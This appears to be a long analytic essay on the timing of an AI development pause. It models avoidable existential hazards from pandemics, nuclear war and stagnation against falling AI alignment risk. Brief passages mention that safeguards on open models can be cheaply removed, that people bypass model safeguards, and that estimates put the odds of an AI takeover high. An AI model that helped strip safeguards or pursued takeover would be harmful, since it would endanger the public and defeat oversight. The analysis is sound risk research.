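- Anyone with access to a model's internal settings can often remove its safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that weakening those of one open model cost only a few hundred dollars.
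- Alignment research makes AI more pleasant and reliable to use, which attracts customers and investment and so brings superintelligence closer.

On this view, if one company succeeds at alignment, other developers can still build something different unless that company comes to dominate the world, which Nielsen does not want either.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his worry is that people have usually let new technologies spread and dealt with problems as they appeared, using police, regulation and control of equipment, and that in future they would have superintelligence to help. He answers that this works only if the problems arrive slowly enough, and that nothing guarantees a defence against every weapon. In a later postscript he adds the objection that someone in 5000 BCE who imagined individuals with a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin, yet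 laws and political institutions improved. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough next time.

Whether Nielsen's argument favours a pause depends on what human scientists would discover without AI. He says that superintelligence might quickly uncover dangerous recipes that humans would take centuries to find, or would never find. In either case, hurrying to build AI for protection would be a mistake, since the danger would be remote or absent without AI. If human scientists would find the same recipes within a few decades, the order-of-arrival argument regains its force. Alexander and Ord both expect serious dangers from biotechnology this century. Nielsen's essay gives no strong reason to think them wrong, and the idea of mirror bacteria, which he uses as an example, came from ordinary human research.

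### Experiments on AI and biological risk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet only, and the other 77 access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

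Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with no benefit or a doubling, but not a tenfold increase. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

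AI makes a much bigger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Experts, who had only the internet, also attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them.

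One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. Another is that the models of mid-2025 made mistakes. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks to investigate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports their findings on one task that required planning at a computer before the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with AI as requesting the right materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

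Practical skill may also matter less as laboratories become more automated. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. Turner notes that the published results do not show that beginners could use it for dangerous work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard.

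AI companies have become more worried about their own models. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping beginners cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter safeguards it reserves for models that might give such help, though it was unsure how well test results reflected real assistance. Transformer summarises tests by Google and Anthropic in which experts tried to get help with biological threats. The models generally made experts faster, but confused beginners with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the findings are best treated as a lower bound on what AI can do at the end of 2026.

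None of these studies measures the risk of extinction. The laboratory trial tested whether beginners could follow established methods, but a pathogen that could kill everyone would have to be new. The experts Transformer interviewed doubted that even the best virologists could design one with the AI of early 2026. Most worried more about trained scientists than about beginners. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Motive seems to be at least as scarce as skill. Amodei, quoted by Transformer, worries that powerful AI could give skill to people who already have the motive.

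Experts in the survey described earlier expected the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold once AI could match a team of virologists. The trial used models from about the time AI reached that level. The 1.4-fold effect on beginners gives little support to a fivefold rise in risk, but the experts may have been thinking of help for skilled attackers, which the trial did not examine.

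Evidence on defensive uses is thinner. No trial of similar size appears to have measured how much AI speeds up vaccine development or outbreak detection. *Preparing for Launch*, a collection of proposals from the Washington think tank IFP, says too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence over attack. If that is right, the present balance between attack and defence reflects funding choices as well as what AI can do.

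### AI and nuclear stability

The risk of nuclear war may be highest in the period before AI could provide protection. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A superintelligence that could safely disarm a nuclear power would remove that ability, and a government that saw a rival close to building one would have a reason to attack first or to prepare its own weapons to launch more quickly. AI well short of superintelligence could have a similar effect if it made hidden submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

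Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that competition over AI could create a kind of cold war, making conflict more likely and cooperation on other dangers harder. Automation is another worry. Nielsen points to Dead Hand, a Soviet system built to launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Governments may be more willing to hand such decisions to machines than they admit, so a promise to keep humans in charge offers little assurance unless someone can verify it.

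AI could also reduce nuclear risk by spotting false alarms or helping inspectors check treaties. But on Ord's figures, even removing all nuclear risk would add only about 0.001% per year to the avoidable hazard. A war's effect on the politics of AI would probably matter more.

### What existing AI could do during a pause

Most proposed pauses would leave existing models in use, so AI could keep improving defences. A pause would forgo only the extra protection that more capable AI could add. Suppose a superintelligence would remove nine tenths of the risk from engineered pandemics, which is 0.034% per year on Ord's estimate. Waiting would then leave in place an avoidable risk of about 0.031% per year. If existing AI and ordinary public health measures halved the pandemic risk during the pause, the avoidable risk would fall to about 0.015% per year.

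Existing models can also increase the danger. If AI makes biology riskier before it becomes strong enough to protect people, the worst time to stop is after the risk has risen but before the protection arrives, and a pause at the level of late 2026 might do that. A pause would slow general scientific progress, but existing models would still speed up biology and advise anyone who bypassed their safeguards.

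A pause could include measures against this. David Manheim suggests removing the microbiology of infectious diseases from the training data of general models, and thinks this would be worth the loss to research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, recommends limiting access to the riskiest specialised biology tools to verified users. Limiting access works only if people can't easily rebuild the tools. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to test whether coding agents can do so from published papers (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

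Many of the most useful defences hardly need AI. Manheim told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, test sewage for new pathogens and clean the air in public buildings. The United States has moved in the opposite direction, laying off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025. A government that neglects cheap defences now might also neglect better ones designed by a superintelligence, unless the AI could build and run them without anyone's approval.

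Existing AI is less able to provide the other two kinds of help. It can draft a treaty, but it has not made rival governments trust each other, and it cannot police the world's laboratories. It also cannot offer much protection against unforeseen dangers, which make up more than a third of Ord's total for non-AI risks, because nobody yet knows what defences they would require.

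## When another year of waiting lowers total risk

Another year of waiting prolongs the avoidable hazard by a year, but it also gives researchers another year to make AI safer. Waiting lowers total risk as long as the research removes more risk than the delay adds. A simple model of this tradeoff gives a rule for when to stop waiting. It also shows how far off the length of a pause can be when someone chooses it using the natural extinction rate.

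### The break-even rule

Let λ be the yearly extinction hazard while AI is paused, and let p(t) be the probability that an AI launched in year t is aligned. Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the AI is aligned. The model treats a misaligned AI as a total failure. It ignores everything else people might gain or lose by waiting, including the lives of those who would die of old age.

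1. The chance of surviving for t years is S(t) = e^(−λt).
2. The chance of success from launching in year t is S(t) × p(t).
3. Moving the launch date later changes that chance at the rate S(t) × (p′ − λp), where p′ is the yearly gain in p.

Since S(t) is always positive, waiting helps while p′ is greater than λp, or

p′ / p > λ

The hazard is multiplied by p because a disaster during the wait destroys only the remaining chance of success. If a launch had a 50% chance of going well, a 1% risk of disaster beforehand would lower the overall chance of success by half a percentage point. This way of weighing safety against exposure comes from Damon Binder, who published it in 2021, and from Bostrom, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

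The rule becomes more specific if the AI risk, r = 1 − p, falls at a constant proportional rate δ. Then p′ equals δr, and waiting helps until the AI risk has fallen to

r* = λ / (λ + δ)

Getting there from a starting risk of r₀ takes

t* = ln(r₀ / r*) / δ years

If the AI risk is already below r*, launching at once minimizes total risk in the model. With a hazard of 0.1% per year and an AI risk that falls by about 10% per year, r* is about 1%. Waiting from that point until the AI risk reached 0.1% would add more risk than it removed.

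A constant hazard also limits how long any wait can be worthwhile, however good the research is. Suppose an AI launched today would have an 80% chance of being aligned. Even if waiting led to perfectly safe AI, it would lower total risk only if humanity had a better than 80% chance of surviving the wait. That chance drops below 80% after 223 years if the hazard is 0.1% per year, and after 22 years if it is 1%.

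### Which hazard to use

The right value for λ is the avoidable hazard, not the natural rate or the total risk from everything except AI.

To see why, let the yearly non-AI risk be μ₀ before a successful launch and μ₁ after it. The chance of reaching some distant year H in safety is

e^(−μ₀t) × p(t) × e^(−μ₁(H − t)) = e^(−μ₁H) × e^(−(μ₀ − μ₁)t) × p(t)

The factor e^(−μ₁H) is the same for every launch date, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is the original formula, with λ equal to the avoidable hazard, μ₀ − μ₁.

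Bostrom's formula for the best launch date has a similar term, though his hazards are the yearly death rates of individuals. Under this formula, the smaller the gap between the death rates before and after launch, the longer it is best to wait. If AI would not change the death rate, it is never best to launch.

Counting only the risk that AI would remove, rather than the total, can lengthen the best wait by more than a decade. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by about 10% per year. With Ord's total of 0.09% per year, the best wait is 31 years. If AI halved only the pandemic risk and left the others unchanged, the avoidable risk would be 0.017% per year and the best wait would be 48 years.

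### A worked example

If an AI launched today would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and this risk falls at a rate of δ = 0.1 per year, the risk would be about 18% after one year, 7% after ten years and 1% after thirty. These figures are original calculations from the rule, not published estimates.

| True avoidable hazard per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Success if launched now | Success after the best wait | Success after a 99-year wait |
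|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (the natural rate) | 0.001% | 99 years | 80% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 80% | 84% | 37% |

The last column shows the effect of using the natural rate by mistake. Someone who believed that asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only dangers would recommend a 99-year wait. If the avoidable hazard were really 0.1% per year, that wait would give a 91% chance of success, five percentage points below the best possible result but well above the 80% from launching at once. If the hazard were 1% per year, the same wait would give a 37% chance, and launching at once would be more than twice as likely to succeed.

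The mistake matters much less for a short pause. A ten-year wait gives a 93% chance of success at the natural rate, 92% at 0.1% per year and 84% at 1%, all better than launching now. In this example, the first year of waiting lowers total risk unless the avoidable hazard exceeds 2.5% per year, far above any estimate in the surveys of nuclear and biological extinction risk. Someone relying on the comforting argument could therefore be right about whether to begin a pause but wrong by decades about when to end it.

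Whether another year of waiting lowers total risk depends on how high the AI risk is at the start. If it were only 5% today and fell by 1% of its value each year, the first year of waiting would lower total risk only if the avoidable hazard, λ, were below 0.053% per year. Waiting that year would therefore raise total risk if λ were Ord's full 0.09%, but lower it if λ were the 0.017% that AI might remove.

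### How fast safety research works

If the AI risk starts at 20% but falls a tenth as fast, at δ = 0.01, the best wait is about 760 years at the natural rate, 79 years at a hazard of 0.1% per year, and no wait at all at 1%. Waiting 760 years on the assumption that the natural rate applies would give a 47% chance of success if the true hazard were 0.1%, and about one in 2,000 if it were 1%.

When research is slower, the best wait is not always longer. The next table also contains original calculations, with the hazard kept at 0.1% per year and the starting AI risk at 20%.

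| Rate at which AI risk falls (δ) | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 99% |
| 0.1 | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.01 | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.005 | 36 years | 80.4% |
| 0.004 or less | None | 80% |

A long pause is not worthwhile if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves too little to justify the added exposure to natural risks. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model, where intermediate rates of progress produce the longest delays. So someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible and someone who thinks it is easy could both oppose a long pause, although the pessimist might prefer never to launch if the natural risk that AI could prevent is tiny.

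Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to reality because, as Gan points out, no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Published guesses differ enormously. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives one example in its August 2026 policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulators could cut this to about 40%, while keeping the United States ahead of China, by slowing the companies according to their assessed risk. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

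To convert the example into a rate, Gan assumes that the slowdown is a twelve-month pause, though the group does not. A month of safety research then removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64%. That corresponds to a δ of about 1, the top row of the table. The 2022 guess of one percentage point per year from a starting risk of 50% begins at a δ of 0.02, about one-fiftieth of Gan's rate. In the table's example, the best wait is about five years at Gan's rate and 72 years at the 2022 rate.

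People who want to slow down have the same disagreement. Amodei wants companies to pace their progress so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, even with AI helping with the research. Two years would cut a 20% risk to 2.7% if δ were 1, but only to 16% if δ were 0.1. America's lead over China might be long enough at the faster rate but is far too short at the slower one, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement.

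How much safety research a pause produces depends on what companies do with their computing power. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if a paused company uses all its computing power to serve customers. If the company instead moves the computing power it used for building stronger models into safety work, knowledge grows at 2.16 times the usual speed. Moving all its computing power into safety, twenty times the usual share, raises this only to 2.74 times, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. He chose these figures for illustration, but a pause that only forbids training could plausibly achieve much less than one that also pays for safety research.

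Governments could begin a pause before knowing δ and use the pause to measure it. Suppose the AI risk will either fall at δ = 0.1 or not fall at all. At a hazard of 0.1% per year, a five-year trial pause would raise the chance of success from 80% to 87% if the research worked, and lower it to 79.6% if the research achieved nothing. The trial is worthwhile if the research has at least a 5% chance of working. At a hazard of 1% per year, that chance would have to be slightly better than even.

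This reasoning favours choosing a policy for when to launch over fixing a launch date. Bostrom models a version in which developers test a finished system as they make it safer, launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that looks acceptable, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected outcome if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

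### The 2022 estimate in full

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, puts numbers on both sides of the comparison. McAleese set the starting level of AI risk at 50%, between two extremes, because researchers in 2022 had done only a little alignment work. He thought that a superintelligence built with no such work might carry a risk of 90% or more, while Ord's estimate of 10% for AI risk this century assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce it.

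He guessed that progress would be one percentage point per year, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He expected the easier discoveries to run out, but he also expected more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as the design of advanced AI became clearer. He assumed these effects would roughly cancel, leaving progress steady.

He compared that gain with Ord's figures for the other risks: 0.0001% per year from natural causes, about 0.003% per year from all state risks, and about 8% per century, or a little over 0.08% per year, from new technologies other than AI. Their total is several hundred times the natural rate, but waiting still lowers overall risk. The break-even rule makes the margin larger than a direct comparison of these figures would, because humanity's chance of success starts at only 50%. The first year of waiting adds a full percentage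 point to that chance, while the other risks subtract about 0.045 points.

If AI risk falls steadily by one percentage point per year, the rule implies waiting the full fifty years until it reaches zero. This would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 96%. Launching earlier would do better only if the non-AI hazard exceeded 1% per year.

Steady progress is the most questionable assumption. One early reader of the paper objected that going from a 2% risk to a 1% risk would surely take longer than going from 50% to 49%. If the risk instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, it would start falling at the same pace but still be 18% after fifty years. The best wait would then be longer, at about 123 years, and the chance of success would be lower, at 86%. McAleese expected that if the easier discoveries ran out, the yearly gain from research would eventually fall below the yearly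 risk from other technologies, so he doubted that a very long delay would be wise.

Research could also speed up late in a long delay. The paper suggests that genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent people over the next several decades. They could speed up alignment research, though they would probably speed up AI development too. This possibility is too speculative to plan a pause around.

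Nearly every input is a guess. McAleese chose the 50% starting risk and assumed that it falls linearly, by one percentage point a year, while the estimates of other risks come from Ord's personal judgement. The paper also assumes that an aligned superintelligence could remove all other existential risks. If it could remove only some of them, the paper overstates how much risk waiting adds.

McAleese argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, since the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is true of natural causes and the state risks, but not of the full comparison. If research lowered the AI risk by only 0.1 points per year, the first year of waiting would remove little more than twice as much risk as it added. If Ord's figures were also three times too low, which he considers quite possible, the added risk would be 0.135 points and launching at once would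 be better. An error in only one of these guesses would probably not overturn the conclusion.

A similar calculation from an online discussion about pausing starts from a much lower AI risk. If building AI now carries a 10% risk and other risks are 0.1% per year, a ten-year delay makes sense if it would bring the AI risk below 9%. The exact threshold is 9.1%, because some disasters during the wait would occur in worlds where the AI launch would have failed anyway. Research would only have to remove about a tenth of the AI risk in a decade, which is a modest requirement. The person who gave the example also expected nuclear and pandemic risks to rise as superintelligence approached, which would increase the reduction needed.

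### When someone else might launch first

The basic rule assumes that nobody launches a superintelligence before the planned date. Suppose instead that an unpaused actor has a probability q of launching one each year, and that its AI would be aligned with probability p₀. The extension of the rule below is also an original calculation.

During a year of waiting, research raises the chance of success by p′. The other hazards reduce it by λp, as before. If the unpaused actor launches, humanity's chance of success changes from p to p₀, so the expected loss is q(p − p₀). Waiting therefore helps while

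p′ > λp + q(p − p₀)

If the unpaused actor is exactly as likely to build aligned AI as the paused developers would be, the last term is zero. If it is less careful, waiting adds more risk. The term grows as the paused developers improve, because if someone else launches first, a better chance of aligned AI is lost.

The table shows the best wait when the avoidable hazard is 0.1% per year, the paused developers' risk starts at 20% and falls at δ = 0.1, and the unpaused actor's risk stays the same throughout.

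| Yearly chance that an unpaused actor launches (q) | Best wait if its AI risk is 20% | Best wait if its AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1% | 20 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 18 months |
| 10% | 6 years | None |

If a reckless group has a 1% chance each year of launching an AI with a 50% risk of catastrophe, it adds 0.5% to the yearly chance of catastrophe. That is five times the 0.1% from nuclear weapons, pathogens and everything else in λ. For pauses longer than a decade, the quality of enforcement therefore matters at least as much as the size of the non-AI risks. It matters even more if research is slower. If δ were 0.01, the same launch risk would be enough to rule out waiting.

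Some of this danger may also be unavoidable. The formula assumes that an aligned AI would stop anyone from launching a misaligned one later. If it could not, hurrying to launch first would remove only part of the danger, as with the nuclear risk, and the waits in the table would be too short.

The value of q depends partly on how unpaused actors see their own position. A government that feared destruction by its enemies might think it faced a hazard of 1% per year, even if the hazard to humanity was only 0.1%. If it applied the rule to its own hazard, with δ = 0.1, it would launch once the AI risk fell to 9%, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

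This means publishing safety research could increase total risk. Suppose a new technique cuts the AI risk from 15% to 5%. A government that would not have launched at 15% would launch at 5%, long before humanity as a whole should want it to. But if the government was going to launch anyway, publishing the technique would make the launch safer. The inventors would have to judge whether the government would launch without the technique.

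### Safety research that needs advanced models

The rule assumes that progress in safety comes with time. But if researchers can learn the most important things only by studying very capable models, they might learn little during a pause at a low level of capability.

Amodei makes this argument about the 2023 call for a pause. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he considers that call premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

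Bostrom models this idea in several phases. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have the advanced system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual decline as the easier problems run out. He therefore recommends reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The length of the pause he recommends also reflects the interests of people alive today, but his view of when research is most productive does not depend on them.

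The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is worth more late in development than early on, because the danger of going too fast is greater then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The Project criticises fixed limits on research computing because they would add most of the extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak.

Suppose research cuts the remaining AI risk by 2% per year with today's models and by 10% per year with much more capable ones. A ten-year pause starting now would lower a 20% risk to 16%. Two more years of development followed by an eight-year pause would lower it to 9%, even if nobody learned anything during the first two years. But if those two years of development carried more than about an 8% chance of catastrophe, pausing now would be better.

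Gan tests the timing more carefully in the scenario based on the AI Futures Project's figures. He follows the eighteen months from when AI can automate all software engineering to when it surpasses top experts at almost everything. Without a pause, the risk is 75%. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a twelve-month pause works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk to 15%. The beginning is still the best time if research becomes three times as productive by the end, because a later pause leaves the earlier steps unprotected.

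Delaying the pause lowers risk noticeably only if research becomes three times as productive and half of what people learn early on stops being useful for the final models. The best time to begin is then about nine months into the period, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. That three-point difference is small next to the roughly 45 percentage points by which pausing at all lowers the risk. The numbers depend on the group's guesses and Gan's chosen formulas, but they weaken the argument that an early pause is a waste. They are less informative about a pause that begins years before AI can automate software engineering, when models might be too weak to teach researchers much.

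### Hazards that change over time

A rising hazard shortens the best wait. In the worked example, a constant avoidable hazard of 0.01% per year would justify waiting 53 years. If the hazard began at that level but doubled every ten years, perhaps because more people learned how to make dangerous pathogens, the best wait would be 31 years. In that case, a government that set a fixed end date for a pause based on today's hazard would set it more than twenty years too late.

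Bostrom thinks the world is more likely to become more dangerous than to become safer around the time advanced AI becomes possible, and he takes this as a reason to keep a late pause short. His argument holds only if a full launch would remove the new dangers, but a launch might instead intensify the rivalry between states.

The rule can give the wrong answer when a danger is temporary, because it compares only the next year's gain with the next year's hazard and leaves out any safer period that follows. Suppose the hazard is 3% per year for five years, during an international crisis, and then drops to 0.01% for good. With a 20% AI risk and δ = 0.1, the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, so under the rule humanity should launch now, with an 80% chance of success. But humanity would have an 86% chance of surviving the crisis, and could then wait almost safely for decades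 while the AI risk fell close to zero. The overall chance of success would be about 86%, six points higher than if it launched now.

If the world is in an unusually dangerous period that will last until superintelligence ends it, there is a case for hurrying. But waiting may be better, even when the present hazard is high, if better vaccines, treaties or institutions will reduce the danger anyway. Applying the rule properly means adding up the hazards over the whole wait for each possible launch date and comparing the totals.

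### Pauses that end too late or too early

Knowing the best launch date is useful only if people can act on it. Like Matthew Barnett, Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks strict global enforcement would make this more likely, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. Decision-makers might also postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Even perfectly consistent decision-makers could do this. If the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each new generation of leaders could reasonably postpone the launch again.

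In the worked example with a 0.1% hazard, a thirty-year pause raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. If a permanent ban counts as total failure, a chance of about one in six that the pause becomes permanent would cancel that benefit. For a ten-year pause, a chance of about one in eight would be enough. People disagree about whether a permanent ban should count as total failure. Bostrom sees it as the loss of an immense promise, which would make it an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for thousands of years without superintelligence would accept a much higher chance of a permanent ban.

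A pause can also end too soon. Bostrom finds a halt by the leading developer alone relatively attractive. Such a halt ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, but it might last only a few months.

Whether it is worse to end a pause too early or too late depends on the avoidable hazard. At 0.1% per year, ending the thirty-year pause after two years would give an 83% chance of success, while letting it run for 99 years would give 91%. A government that believed the hazard was this low should therefore worry more about the pause ending too early. At 1% per year, the best wait is eight years. Stopping after two would give an 82% chance of success, but continuing for fifty would give 61%, and any pause longer than about nineteen years would be worse than not pausing.

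## Models in which standing still is not safe

The launch-timing rule takes the yearly hazard from nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers as given. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study what makes that hazard rise or fall. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who wrote a widely read essay on the race to superintelligence. They criticise economic models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe", meaning that a society that stopped inventing things would run no risk of destroying itself. In such models, the only reason to accept risk is to become richer. But if dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops inventing keeps those dangers and gives up inventions that might have removed them. They conclude that the pace of progress that minimises existential risk is usually above zero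 and may be high.

Their December 2024 draft works through three cases, which differ in where the danger comes from and whether governments respond to it.

### Dangerous levels of technology

In the simplest case, the yearly hazard h depends only on the level of technology, A. Some inventions raise it, such as ways to engineer pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X:

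X = ∫ h(A) dt

The chance that humanity never causes its own existential catastrophe is e^(−X). If progress never reverses, the world passes through each level of technology exactly once, so adding up the risk level by level gives the same total:

X = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA

The speed of progress at level A is v(A), so the world spends time 1/v(A) there. Faster progress lowers X because the world spends less time at every dangerous level.

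If the world spends 50 years at a level of technology with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress would cut the time to 25 years and the chance to 4.9%.

Now suppose the next level has a higher yearly risk of 0.4% and also lasts 50 years at the normal pace, after which the world is safe.

| Pace of progress | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
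|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.5% | 26% |
| Twice as fast | 14% | 14% |

The faster path is more dangerous for the first fifty years because the world reaches the worse level sooner, but over the whole future it carries about half the risk of the slower path.

A permanent halt is the worst choice in this model. If the world stayed at the first level forever, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 86% after a thousand years and keep rising towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

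The argument works only if technology can eventually reach a safe level. If it can't, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, so the speed affects only when it happens. The draft acknowledges that the first case gives no reason to expect that technology will reach a safe level.

It also measures only whether a catastrophe ever happens. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* says that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% per year now, and that reaching safety means spending thirty years at 2% per year. Those thirty years carry a 45% risk of catastrophe. At today's hazard, the same risk would take about 6,000 years to accumulate. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives forever should still prefer the thirty dangerous years,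 but most people would give the 6,000 years some weight.

### Wealth and spending on safety

The second case offers a reason to expect safety. People can consume everything that their technology allows, or give up part of it to reduce risk. If x is the share they consume, then

consumption = A × x

h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The model requires β to be larger than α. This means that a society which kept its consumption level and put every gain from new technology into safety would see its hazard fall.

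A planner chooses x each year to maximise welfare, and may care very little about the distant future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, another unit of consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption and the hazard turns downwards. In the long run it falls each year by a proportion

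g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the end. The draft uses 1.5, a typical estimate in economics.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

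Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% per year today and peaks around 2049 at a little under 0.2%. They chose the inputs to produce roughly these figures, so the dates are not a prediction. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. It is no higher because the hazard falls slowly after the peak. On the formula above, it eventually declines by only 0.4% of its value each year, a rate at which it takes more than 170 years to halve.

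Jumping ten years ahead in every technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, a ten-year halt to all technology would lower it by about 0.6 points. That reduction is significant but small compared with the 10% or 20% AI risk that many people in this debate accept. A halt that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would offset it.

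Even this may be too high. In a 2020 discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the first draft of the paper, Trammell used a working figure of 1% per century for the present hazard, about a tenth of the rate in the simulation. He guessed that most of it came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%. At that rate, the existential risk during a ten-year halt would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

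### Risk from new experiments

In the third case the danger comes from making discoveries, not from having made them. The hazard then depends on the pace of progress, v:

h = c × A^α × v^ζ × x^β

With policy held fixed (x = 1), the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ c × A^α × v^(ζ − 1) dA

If ζ is 1, the total risk doesn't depend on the pace of experiments. Ten experiments that each carry a 0.5% risk are equally dangerous whether scientists do them in ten years or in twenty. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his models of risky technology, where each discovery is like a round of Russian roulette. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, so slower progress is safer.

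The table shows the total risk of covering a given stretch of technology, starting from a cumulative risk of 0.05 at the normal pace.

| How hazard depends on pace | Half the pace | Normal pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0, the first case) | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| With its square (ζ = 2) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

A commenter on the 2019 draft compared the problem to crossing a street in the rain. A person should run if the rain is falling, but running would make no difference if the raindrops hung motionless in the air.

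The real world presumably has both kinds of danger. According to a passage of the December 2025 version that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes, the safest pace may then be finite, but it stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". A simple example shows why. Let the yearly hazard be s + kv², where s is the risk from existing technology and kv² is the risk from experiments. Dividing by v gives the risk per unit of progress, s/v + kv, which is smallest when

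v = √(s/k)

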